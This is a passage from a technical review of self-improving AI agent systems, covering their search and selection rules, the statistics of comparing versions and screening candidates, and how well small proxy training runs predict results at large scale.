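PrimeScientist doesn't change itself, but it applies the same kind of search to research plans. It must also choose between developing a promising line of work and trying another. A language model writes and revises the plans, and a coding agent carries them out. The plans form a tree, and each branch has a value *Q*, the average result of the plans tested in it.

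Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, make the choice depend on how much of the budget remains. The system picks a tested branch with a probability proportional to *Q^α*, where

*α* = min(1/*r*, 10)

and *r* is the share of the budget that is left. For an untested branch, it replaces *Q* with an estimate based on the parent's value and the planner's own prediction.

If two branches have values of 0.6 and 0.5, the system picks the better one 55% of the time at the start, when *α* is 1. This rises to 59% with half the budget left and 86% with a tenth left. The exponent 1/*r* is the same quantity as *τ* in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine multiplies its evidence by *τ*, so its choices still allow for the greater uncertainty about a clade with few tests. PrimeScientist's formula ignores how many tests lie behind an average, so a branch with one lucky result can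 count as much as a branch with twenty good ones.

Yu and colleagues compared this rule with four others while keeping the planner, the coding agent and the tree the same:

- random choice
- greedy choice, which always takes the best branch
- UCT, which applies an upper confidence bound to the branches of a tree
- the same formula with a fixed exponent

The adaptive rule earned the highest overall reward. Because everything else stayed the same, this is good evidence that accounting for the remaining budget helped on these tasks.

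PrimeScientist and Karpathy's AutoResearch differ in more than their selection rule. On 12 AI research tasks with equal token budgets, PrimeScientist's average reward was 10.3% higher, and it made 50.6% fewer research attempts. If both systems exhausted their budgets, PrimeScientist used about twice as many tokens per attempt, including planning. Making fewer attempts saves experimental compute when each attempt involves training a model, but the budgets count only tokens, so the results don't show how many GPU-hours this saves.

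### Learning the search rule from past searches

All the systems so far use a fixed, human-written rule to choose which version to build on. Zhang and colleagues left it to future work to let the Darwin Gödel Machine change its own rule. Testing a new rule normally requires running a whole search, which may cost thousands of dollars.

*Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reusing the records of past searches. A finished search leaves a tree of attempts with a score for each, and the system can test many rules on that same tree. Each rule may open branches in a different order or stop earlier, and the system looks up each result instead of running the attempt again.

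The system first runs a real search with its current rule and stores the search tree. A language model then rewrites the rule several times, and the system scores each rewrite on all the stored trees. Rules score higher for finding good results in few attempts and for running attempts in parallel. The highest-scoring rule directs the next real search.

The new rule can never score worse than the old one on the stored trees, because the old rule is among the candidates. It may still do worse in the next search. A replay includes only attempts made under earlier rules, so it can't give a rule credit for finding a branch that no earlier search explored.

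Zheng and colleagues compared Dream-RSI with a version that never changes its starting rule, giving both the same agents and budget limit in each round. The task was to speed up four GPU kernels. On two of them, Dream-RSI matched the fixed rule's final result with 2.4 and 1.8 times fewer attempts. On the other two, it produced kernels that performed 2.1 and 1.4 times as well with a similar number of attempts. These counts include only attempts in real searches, not the language model's work on rewriting the rule.

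Dream-RSI also improved an agent's scaffold by over eight points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. This is the test closest to self-improvement, but without a fixed-rule comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning the rule. That comparison would require another full search, which Zheng and colleagues estimated would cost over $100,000.

### What the comparisons hold equal

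Most of these comparisons match one kind of budget and leave another free:

| Comparison | Matched | Not matched or not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: full system and variants | starting agent | money: about $22,000 for the full system on SWE-bench, about $10,000 for the variant with no archive or a fixed editor |
| Wang and colleagues: Huxley and Darwin machines | 800 test evaluations | compute for writing versions |
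| Fu and colleagues: SIFT and the Huxley machine | language models; evaluations only roughly | number of versions |
| Yu and colleagues: PrimeScientist and AutoResearch | tokens | CPU and GPU time |
| Zheng and colleagues: learned and fixed rules | budget limit per round | compute for rewriting the rule |

Few of the projects show how much results vary from run to run. Three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the Huxley-Gödel Machine varied as much, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points from chance alone. The actual difference was 3.4 points on each benchmark. Both differences favor choosing by clade, which helps a little, but they are still weak evidence that it finds better agents.

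Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger differences, such as the savings in CPU-hours and the gap between systems that keep an archive and those that don't. So it is fairly safe to conclude that a system should be able to return to old versions and should stop testing poor ones early. It is still unclear which of the more refined rules is best.

### From scaffolds to model training

All the self-improving agents here change only their scaffolds. Wang and colleagues think their method could also work on a model's weights, but they haven't tried it.

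In SIFT, testing a version takes 50 times as much compute as writing it, so it makes sense to write many versions and test selectively. When each version is a newly trained model, creating it usually takes far more compute than testing it. Suppose each training run used as much compute as 1,000 test evaluations. Training the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 55 versions would then take the equivalent of 55,000 evaluations, while testing them would take only 800. It would make sense to test each model much more thoroughly before training another.

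Clade estimates also need results from a version's descendants, and a laboratory with enough compute for about nine full-size training runs would have almost none to compare. The method could work for small models, where hundreds of runs are possible.

Gains from better scaffolds depend on the model they are used with. Zhang and colleagues moved their best SWE-bench agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not used during the search, and it solved 59.5% of the problems, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. When they moved their best Polyglot agent to the same model, the score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. A laboratory that replaces its model may therefore have to search for a good scaffold again.

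## How much of the budget should go to checking results?

Many search rules for self-improving agents have such similar scores that a few lucky tests could explain which one came out ahead. A self-improving system faces the same uncertainty whenever it compares two versions of itself. Running more tests reduces the uncertainty but leaves less of the budget for new candidates.

### The cost of certainty

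Suppose the current version solves 50% of tasks and a new one solves 52%. The improver wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% *power*. It also wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent tasks it needs for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

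| True success rates | Tasks for each version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | about 90 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many tasks. At the prices in the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, testing both versions on 9,800 tasks would cost about $1,600 on Polyglot and $114,000 on SWE-bench. Polyglot has only 225 problems, so the improver would have to repeat them. Repeating them gives a more precise estimate of how well a version does on those problems, but not on others.

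A self-improving system often needs much less certainty, because it only has to choose a version. If it tests both versions on 1,000 tasks and keeps the higher scorer, it picks the better one about 81% of the time, with a tenth of the tests. With 100 tasks it picks the better one 61% of the time, and the wrong choice is only two percentage points worse. Greater certainty justifies more tests when a mistake would waste a lot of compute, for instance when the next step is to train a large model with the new method.

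### False winners

Errors become more common when the improver tests many changes. Suppose it tests 700, as many as Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried, and all of them are useless. If each has a 5% chance of passing as an improvement, about 35 will pass. (A test that looks for differences in both directions splits the 5% between false improvements and false declines, so it would produce about 18 of each.)

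If 20 of the 700 changes really help and the test detects 80% of those, the improver finds 16 real improvements. But 34 of the other 680 changes also pass, so about two thirds of the changes that pass are useless. A useless change may do little harm by itself, but the improver may run more tests trying to refine it.

The best score from many noisy tests is also usually higher than the true success rate of the version that earned it. If 100 versions each have a true success rate of 50% and the improver tests each on 60 problems, the best score will be about 66% on average. This can stop progress in a loop that accepts only record scores. A new version that truly solves 60% of problems would have less than a one-in-five chance of reaching 66%, so the loop would usually reject it and keep a worse version that got lucky.

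When versions do differ, an improver can correct for luck by moving each score towards the average:

estimate = average + [*σ*² / (*σ*² + *s*²)] × (score − average),

where *σ* is the spread (standard deviation) of the true success rates and *s* is the standard error of one test. If *σ* is 5 points and *s* is 6.5, the factor is about 0.37. A version that scored 66% when the average was 50% then has an estimated true rate of about 56%. The formula assumes that true rates and errors both follow bell curves.

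### Retests, held-out tasks and paired comparisons

Retesting only the winners, on new tasks, is the remedy that takes the least compute. In the example with 20 real improvements, retesting the 50 winners would keep about 13 of the 16 real ones and only 2 of the 34 false ones. This adds 50 tests, or 7% of the original number. The improver could instead set a standard so strict that 700 useless changes would rarely produce a winner, but every test would then need about 3.5 times as many tasks.

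*Held-out tasks* are tasks that the system never uses to choose between versions, so they give a fair score for the version it finally picks. Darzi and colleagues divided Polyglot's 225 problems into 16 for training their predictor, 64 for guiding the search and 145 for scoring the final agent. Testing one agent on 145 problems takes little compute compared with a search of 9,280 evaluations. The larger drawback is that holding out problems leaves fewer for the search, which makes its choices noisier.

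A *paired comparison* gives both versions the same tasks and looks at those where their results differ. The number of tasks needed is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²,

where *b* is the share of tasks that only the new version solves and *c* the share that only the old one solves. If *b* is 6% and *c* is 4%, the difference is again two points, but about 1,950 tasks are enough. The saving depends on how similar the versions are. If their results differed on half of all tasks, as they would for two unrelated versions with these success rates, the improver would again need 9,800.

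Pairing needs no extra tests if the system has stored its parent version's results on the same tasks. But if the parent got lucky on those tasks, all its children will look worse than they are, so it's worth rerunning the parent occasionally.

### Drafting ahead of the checks

An improver can also save tests by writing several edits before it checks any of them. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call their version SpecRSI in *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens*. It is based on speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them together. SpecRSI can build on a version it has only partly tested, so intermediate versions may never get a full test, but it adopts a version only after running every required check on it.

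Drafting several edits before checking them together is more efficient when most edits are sound. Suppose a draft takes 1 unit of budget, a full check takes 10, and one bad edit makes the combined version fail. Drafting and checking three edits separately takes 33 units, while drafting all three and checking them together takes 13. If each edit has a 90% chance of being sound, the combined check passes 73% of the time and yields about twice as many accepted edits per unit as separate checks. If each has a 50% chance, the combined check passes only 12.5% of the time, and separate checks yield more accepted edits per unit. The two methods break even when each edit has about a 63% chance of being sound.

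SpecRSI decides between drafting and checking by estimating how much verified improvement each would lead to before the budget runs out:

*Q* = 𝔼[*F*_end − *F*_now − *λC* − *μL*],

where *F* is the lead of the best fully checked version over the starting version, *C* is the remaining cost and *L* the remaining time. The weights *λ* and *μ* turn cost and time into points. Xu and colleagues normally set both to zero, so cost matters only because the budget has a hard limit. A small neural network learns to estimate *Q* from completed searches.

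Suppose 6 units of compute are left and a full check takes 4. Version B has a 60% chance of beating the best checked version by 2 points, so checking it is worth an expected 1.2 points. The improver could instead spend 1 unit drafting a successor to B with a 40% chance of a 4-point gain. Drafting and then checking the successor is worth an expected 1.6 points, so the improver should draft first. A third version might offer a 10-point gain, but if checking it took 7 units, the check would be worth nothing because the improver couldn't finish it.

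The same reasoning applies to individual checks. If a version needs three checks before adoption, running one achieves nothing unless the system can also run the other two. SpecRSI therefore estimates the value of all the remaining checks together. On a battery-modelling task, this raised the average gain from 4.8 to 6.3 percentage points and slightly reduced token use. In another experiment on the same task, estimating the value of continuing gave 1.32 points more than estimating a candidate's quality alone, with 7.4% fewer tokens.

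### SpecRSI against Janus and MetaRSI

SpecRSI's closest rival is *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for problems where one real test can take hours. A language model writes small programs that predict the result of the real test, and Janus uses the predictions to decide which candidates to test first. Unlike SpecRSI, Janus never builds on a candidate that hasn't passed a real test.

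Xu and colleagues gave both systems the same number of full evaluations on five scientific tasks. Gains are measured on each task's own scale and averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Full evaluations | Gain with Janus | Gain with SpecRSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery model | 140 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Network queues | 130 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Optical device | 160 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Chemical reactor | 135 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
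| Perishable stock | 120 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

These differences are much larger than the variation between runs, but they may be weaker evidence about Janus than they seem. Xu and colleagues wrote their own versions of three of the tasks, and their battery task is to fit a model to measurements, whereas the one in the Janus paper is to design a fast-charging method. The results for a simpler baseline also differ between the two papers. A standard statistical predictor did worse than no predictor on four of Liu and colleagues' five tasks, but better on all five of Xu and colleagues' tasks. Independent tests on the original tasks would settle how large the advantage is.

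In one case involving a battery, Janus simulated two edits separately, and its predictor then rejected a version that combined them. SpecRSI drafted three edits, ran one quick check and simulated the result once. Running and reading simulations took 62% of Janus's tokens and 39% of SpecRSI's, and SpecRSI used another 8% for the quick check. These shares exclude the simulator's own computing time.

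The other main rival, from *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), sets the order in which an agent's training data, scaffold and model weights are improved. With the same permissions and search limits, SpecRSI scored 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points higher on four benchmarks of command-line work, coding, science questions and competition mathematics. The mathematics benchmark has only 30 problems, so the 4.4-point lead there is a little over one problem. When Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with twenty language models, SpecRSI's average lead was between 1.3 and 2.7 points. It is odd that this range excludes the 3.9-point average lead from the main comparison, because the model used there is one of the twenty.

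Xu and colleagues also compared SpecRSI with the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 50 coding problems, running each system five times per problem. Both systems succeeded in 155 of the 250 pairs of runs, and both failed in 80. SpecRSI alone succeeded in the other 15, a difference of six percentage points with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 7.8. If the two sets of 250 results had come from unrelated tasks, the interval would have run from about −2 to 14. Pairing narrows the interval a great deal, but the 15 wins could come from as few as three problems, so they are weak evidence of how SpecRSI would do on others.

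Planning can also use more compute than it saves. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues limited the tokens for drafting and checking but not for planning. At the tightest limit, drafting and checking used about 6,300 tokens per search, while planning and related work used about 35,700. The extra planning could still be worthwhile if each check runs a long simulation, because the token count doesn't include the compute used by simulations.

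### Scoring edits before they run

Darzi and colleagues use a simpler predictor than those in Janus. It scores each drafted edit with a weighted sum of the parent's success rate and eight numbers computed from the edit's text, then picks one of every eight edits for testing.

To find the weights, each run first tests 96 edits four times on each of 16 problems, which takes 6,144 evaluations. On Polyglot, testing the 24 parents of some of those edits takes another 1,536, and testing the original agent takes 64. That leaves 1,536 of the 9,280 evaluations for the search.

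The predictor's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34 with the measured results. At that accuracy, picking the highest-scored of eight edits brings roughly a fifth to a third of the gain from a perfect ranking. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because the measured results are noisy.

The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that the final agent solved, averaged over twelve runs. "Parent only" is the same method with a score that ignores the text of the edit.

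| Benchmark and model | Starting agent | Parent only | Huxley-Gödel selection | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 81.2 | 84.2 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Polyglot, GPT-4o | 22.0 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the predictor beat the parent-only score by 2.83 points (95% interval 0.65 to 5.01), which is fairly good evidence that the text of an edit contains useful information. Its lead over Huxley-Gödel selection was 1.92 points (95% interval −0.87 to 4.70), so it may be no better than that method. Detecting a true difference of 1.92 points with 80% power would take about 40 runs of each method. The predictor also had the highest average in the other three settings, but Darzi and colleagues give no intervals for its lead over Huxley-Gödel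 selection there.

Their baseline also differs from the original Huxley-Gödel Machine by testing every new version on all 48 or 64 search problems, instead of one problem at a time. On Polyglot, the baseline creates 144 new versions. With the same number of evaluations, the original rule would allow about 240 and test the poor ones less. Unlike the original, the baseline also doesn't reduce exploration as the budget runs out.

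A more basic problem is that Darzi and colleagues are inconsistent about which test results the baseline uses to pick a parent. In some places they say it uses the results of a version's whole clade, as the original does, and in others only the version's own results. In the second case, the baseline would lack the main idea of the original method. The experiment therefore shows that a weak predictor can compete with a simplified form of Huxley-Gödel selection, but not that it beats the full system.

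### Learning from rejected candidates

A system that tests only the candidates it rates highly cannot identify the good ones it rejected. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fully testing a random 30% of the rejects. Its system uses a language model to decide whether each candidate gets a full test, a partial test or none. The model follows a written strategy, which it revises as results come in.

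In five runs on a task of improving a scaffold for competition mathematics, EvoAlloc fully tested a random sample of 132 rejected candidates. Six beat the best score so far, and 33 beat their parents. In five runs on a geometry task, packing 26 circles into a square, it tested a random sample of 296 rejects, of which 22 beat the best score so far and 91 beat their parents. At these rates, the untested rejects probably included about 14 more record-breaking candidates in the mathematics runs and about 51 in the geometry runs. These are likely overestimates, because each new record would have raised the score that later candidates had to beat.

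Dai and colleagues compared EvoAlloc with ShinkaEvolve, the system it builds on, which fully tests nearly every candidate. EvoAlloc matched ShinkaEvolve's final average score after 28 full tests instead of 69 on the mathematics task, and after 26 instead of 148 on the geometry task. These counts exclude 50 earlier test results that EvoAlloc used to write its first strategy. On the mathematics task, collecting those results would take more full tests than the 41 that EvoAlloc saved in one run, so the method would reduce the total number of full tests only from the second run onward.

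With equal numbers of full tests, EvoAlloc's final score on the mathematics task was 39.6%, compared with 35.3% for ShinkaEvolve. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Both scores are also probably too high because they come from the 30 problems that guided the search. On the geometry task, EvoAlloc scored 2.547 and ShinkaEvolve 2.343. A version that discarded half of its candidates at random scored 2.404. Random discarding doesn't favor good candidates, so its lead over ShinkaEvolve suggests how large chance differences can be.

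The results from rejected candidates seem to help EvoAlloc decide better. When Dai and colleagues kept testing rejected candidates but hid the results from the model that made the decisions, the final score fell to 32.2% on the mathematics task and 2.446 on the geometry task. They also tried five sampling rates from 0% to 70% on the geometry task, and EvoAlloc reached ShinkaEvolve's score with the fewest tokens at 30%.

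The way EvoAlloc revises its strategy may make the strategy too strict. It compares the old and new strategies on two candidates that they treat differently. It chooses the strategy that misses fewer record-breaking candidates or, if they tie, the one that calls for fewer tests. All 21 revisions it adopted won because they called for fewer tests. Two candidates are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If 5% to 7% of rejects would set a record, a sample of two would include a record-breaker only about 10% to 14% of the time.

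### When cheap screening pays

A partial test can save compute even when it discards most of the good candidates. At one stage, EvoAlloc's strategy required at least four correct answers on eight problems before running the full test. If those eight problems are as hard as the rest, a good candidate that solves 40% of problems would pass 41% of the time, and a weaker one that solves 30% would pass 19% of the time. In one run, the four-answer rule would have stopped a candidate that got three right and later scored 40% on the full test, a record at the time.

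Let a full test cost 1 unit, a draft *d* and a screening test *c*. If a share *q* of all candidates passes the screen, and a share *s* of the good ones does, screening finds more good candidates for the same budget when

*d* + *c* + *q* < *s*(1 + *d*).

EvoAlloc's full test makes 90 attempts at problems and its partial test makes eight, so *c* is about 0.09. If one candidate in ten is good, *q* is about 0.22. When drafting takes almost no compute, the left side is about 0.30 and the right side 0.41, so the system finds about a third more good candidates even though screening discards 59% of the good ones it drafts. If a draft takes more than about 17% of the compute of a full test, replacing the discarded candidates uses up the compute that screening saves. Screening is also a bad idea when good candidates are so rare that the system can't expect to draft another.

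A predictor that needs training is easier to justify in a long search. Training took 83% of Darzi and colleagues' Polyglot budget, but it would take about 8% of the budget for a search ten times as long, if the predictor stayed accurate.

But predictors often become less accurate as the search moves on to unfamiliar candidates. For example, Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein and let a search follow its predictions. As the search moved away from those variants, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. When the search followed the predictor more freely, it found more candidates that the predictor overrated.

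Janus reduces this problem by rewriting and refitting its predictors as real results arrive. It also regularly tests candidates that no predictor has ranked. On average, it needed 59.1% fewer real tests than a matched system without predictors to reach 99% of that system's final gain. The reduction ranged from 17% to 83% across the five tasks. Without the rewriting step, the final gain was 13% smaller on the network task and 34% smaller on the optical one.

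A predictor that accurately estimates an edit's immediate score can still discard edits that would lead to better versions later. Darzi and colleagues train their predictor on immediate scores, but the best lineage in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run included two versions that scored worse than their parents. An accurate predictor of immediate scores might have rejected both.

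## Can small experiments predict what works at large scale?

When a candidate changes how a large model learns, a full-size test can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Laboratories therefore use smaller or cheaper tests, called *proxy experiments*, to predict the result. The usual proxy is a small model trained with the same change.

### From small models to large ones

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies use small experiments to choose training data. A data team puts together several *data recipes*, which differ in their sources and in how they filter text or remove duplicates. The team trains a small model on each recipe with the same settings and recommends the recipe whose model does best. Another team then tunes the settings for that recipe and trains the large model.

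This method assumes that the best recipe for a small model is also the best for a large one. A laboratory can instead train models of several sizes and fit a *scaling law*, a curve that relates a model's loss to its training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A common form of the curve is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* / *C^α*,

where *C* is compute and *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the laboratory uses. The rest is the *reducible loss*. The constant *A* sets its size and *α* sets how fast it falls. If *α* is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 11%, and if *α* is 0.1, by 21%. The curve has three unknowns, so fitting it takes at least three sizes of model. The laboratory then reads off the predicted loss at full size.

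A curve can fit small training runs well and still mispredict large ones. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used scaling laws to decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that this rule gave too little of the budget to data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note that later work traced the error partly to the small size of the original models. They also derive a formula for how much compute the newer rule saves. By this formula, the newer rule is 3.7 times as efficient at about 10²² FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training), but the two rules are almost equally efficient at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a test at that smaller scale would hardly have distinguished them.

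### What the small test must get right

A small experiment can be useful even if all its scores are wrong, as long as it ranks the training recipes correctly. If small models score 20 points lower than large ones on every recipe, the laboratory will still pick the best recipe, but it may pick the wrong one if the errors are only one point and go in different directions.

Wang and colleagues found that a slight change in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, could reverse the ranking of two datasets. They explain this with an approximation for how one training step changes the loss on held-out text:

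Δ*ℓ* ≈ −*η* (*g*_val · *g*) + (*η*²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*.

Here *η* is the learning rate, *g* is the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) of the loss on the training data, *g*_val is the gradient of the loss on the held-out text, and *H* describes the curvature of the held-out loss. The first term measures how much learning from the training data also helps on the held-out text. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary rates it can outweigh a difference in the first term and reverse the ranking.

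Training small models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual makes comparisons between them rank training data more reliably. The models themselves perform worse than they otherwise would.

A small experiment must also measure something that matters at full size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its benefits weren't obvious until models grew.

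On hard benchmarks, small models may get almost everything wrong, so their accuracy is a poor guide to which is better. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the probability that small models assigned to the correct answer. This raised the share of correct predictions about larger models from near chance to about 80% on two coding benchmarks, but did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

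### A ranking that reverses

Suppose method A has a reducible loss of *C*^(−0.05) and method B has a reducible loss of 1.2 · *C*^(−0.07), where *C* is compute in arbitrary units. B's loss starts out higher but falls faster as compute increases.

| Compute | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.869 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.630 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.456 |

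The curves cross where *C*^0.02 = 1.2, so *C* = 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100 units. A search that uses only 100-unit runs would reject B, because A reaches the same loss with a sixth of the compute. But at a million units, A would need 6.6 times as much compute to match B, and the gap keeps growing as compute increases.

An improver could discover this without a large run. If it trains both methods at 10 and 100 units, it will see B's disadvantage shrink from 14.6% to 9.4% and can extend that trend to predict the crossing. The four runs take 220 units, whereas testing both methods at 10,000 units takes 20,000. But the prediction is so sensitive to noise that a 1% error in B's measured loss at 100 units would move the predicted crossing to about 2,700 or 60,000 units, depending on the error's direction.

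In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that the best choice of training data can change as compute grows. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens of web text and made five filtered versions, the strictest keeping only 2.1% of it. With little compute, the unfiltered text produced the worst models. With enough compute it produced the best, but only when the models had at least 330 million parameters. With a model of 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions still gave better results than the unfiltered text. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to learn from poor text without losing what it learns from good text.

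When more text is available, filtering remains useful at larger compute budgets. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would start to beat using a common filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs, so if this filter does better in small tests, it is probably still the right choice for today's models. The estimate is rough because their largest sample had only 10 billion tokens.

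### How often small runs pick the winner

Magnusson and colleagues ran the largest open test of small-scale predictions. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 data recipes. They repeated the runs with three random seeds and scored the models on ten question-answering benchmarks. For each pair of recipes, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters.

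Experiments with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two recipes would do better at full size about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each small run used about 2% of the compute of a full-size run. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. This count gives a mistake between two nearly equal recipes the same weight as one that would lead to a much worse full-size model. Accuracy rose steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, but it also depended on the benchmark. Results on one set of easy science questions could be predicted with about 100,000 times less compute than a full-size run, while on another benchmark even fairly large models were little better than chance.

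Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes, and none did better than ranking recipes at one size with the same compute. This suggests rankings seldom reverse between these sizes. However, the measured curves crossed often, and they could not always tell real crossings from noise.

Wang and colleagues set a more realistic target by tuning the large model's settings separately for each of 23 recipes. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 when the small models used ordinary learning rates, but rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model when they used very low ones. Wang and colleagues criticise *DataDecide* for not tuning its large models for each recipe, so its 80% figure may not apply to laboratories that do.

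Both studies stop at 1 billion parameters. The largest runs in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 700,000 times less than the frontier runs that Mohri and colleagues cite. Both studies also compare only data recipes, so they don't show how well small runs predict the value of a new optimiser or model design.

### Which improvements depend on scale

For model design, the best evidence comes from retesting past advances. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and several parts of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They measured how much less compute a model needed to reach the same loss with each change. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A transformer with the newer parts also improved with compute at almost the same rate as one without them (*α* was 0.093 and 0.089, respectively).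 A small test would therefore give a fair estimate of how much compute such changes save on a large model.

By contrast, the transformer's own advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, for which *α* was only 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 2.5.

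They then extended the curves to the training budgets of 2023. In this reconstruction, all the advances together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The move from the LSTM to an early transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the newer rule for dividing compute contributed a factor of 3.7. These two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply.

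The total is very uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters. When the researchers changed the difference between the two values of *α* by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and tests on a model with 165 million parameters. Three changes that help at any size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, compared with the factor of 10 to 50 that they give for the transformer at large scale. They group the transformer with advances that often show little or no benefit at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues' direct comparison is better evidence, and it shows a large benefit even in tiny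 models. Researchers relying on a small test would have greatly underestimated the transformer, but they would not have rejected it.

Gundlach and colleagues mention methods like B, which do worse at small scale and better at large scale, only as a possibility. But lists of past advances mostly record ideas that somebody kept, so if small tests have wrongly rejected good methods, few of those methods would appear there.

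Some other improvements probably depend on scale too. Gundlach and colleagues treat the advantage of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant factor of two. But in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies in which this advantage grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ widely, from a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one to a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

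Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may depend even more on scale. This kind of training rewards a model's successes, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, finds it plausible that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time. Forethought also expects the method to depend on scale, but knows of no study that has measured how its benefits change with compute.

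### Many cheap tests or a few large ones

If most gains appear at small scale, a self-improving system can run a very large number of tests. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using only 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would finish such a run in about seven hours, for about $14, so a million dollars would pay for roughly 70,000 runs. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could find many such data improvements simply by running tests.

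Patel and Han don't claim that these gains carry over to large models. The filtering experiments suggest that data quality may matter less at that scale. Many of the model changes were valuable mainly because they kept large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which a small run can't show.

Josephson argues that the biggest gains take a lot of compute to find and confirm. He reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments, since progress did not slow down as the number of frontier-scale runs fell. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. Using 100 H100s for a week costs about $34,000, so a million dollars would pay for only about 30 such tests. In the economic model that counts near-frontier experiments,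 the number a laboratory can run depends directly on how small a useful test can be.

Larger tests can also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought suggests that even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 at today's scale. An improver needs far fewer repeats to detect a difference that large.

Both readings are probably right, but about different kinds of change. The evidence supports using small tests for most adjustments to an existing design and, somewhat less strongly, for choices of data. A new design, or a new rule for how to scale models up, needs tests at several sizes.

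### Dividing the budget among scales

Suppose a laboratory has 25 recipes and small runs as accurate as those in *DataDecide*. Testing all 25 at small scale takes a little over half the compute of one full-size run. If the recipes' true values and the test errors follow bell curves, choosing the top scorer gives about 81% of the gain over an average recipe that choosing the best would give. If the laboratory instead trains the top three at full size and keeps the best, it gets about 95%. This takes three full-size runs, two more than training only the top scorer, while testing every recipe at full size would take 25.

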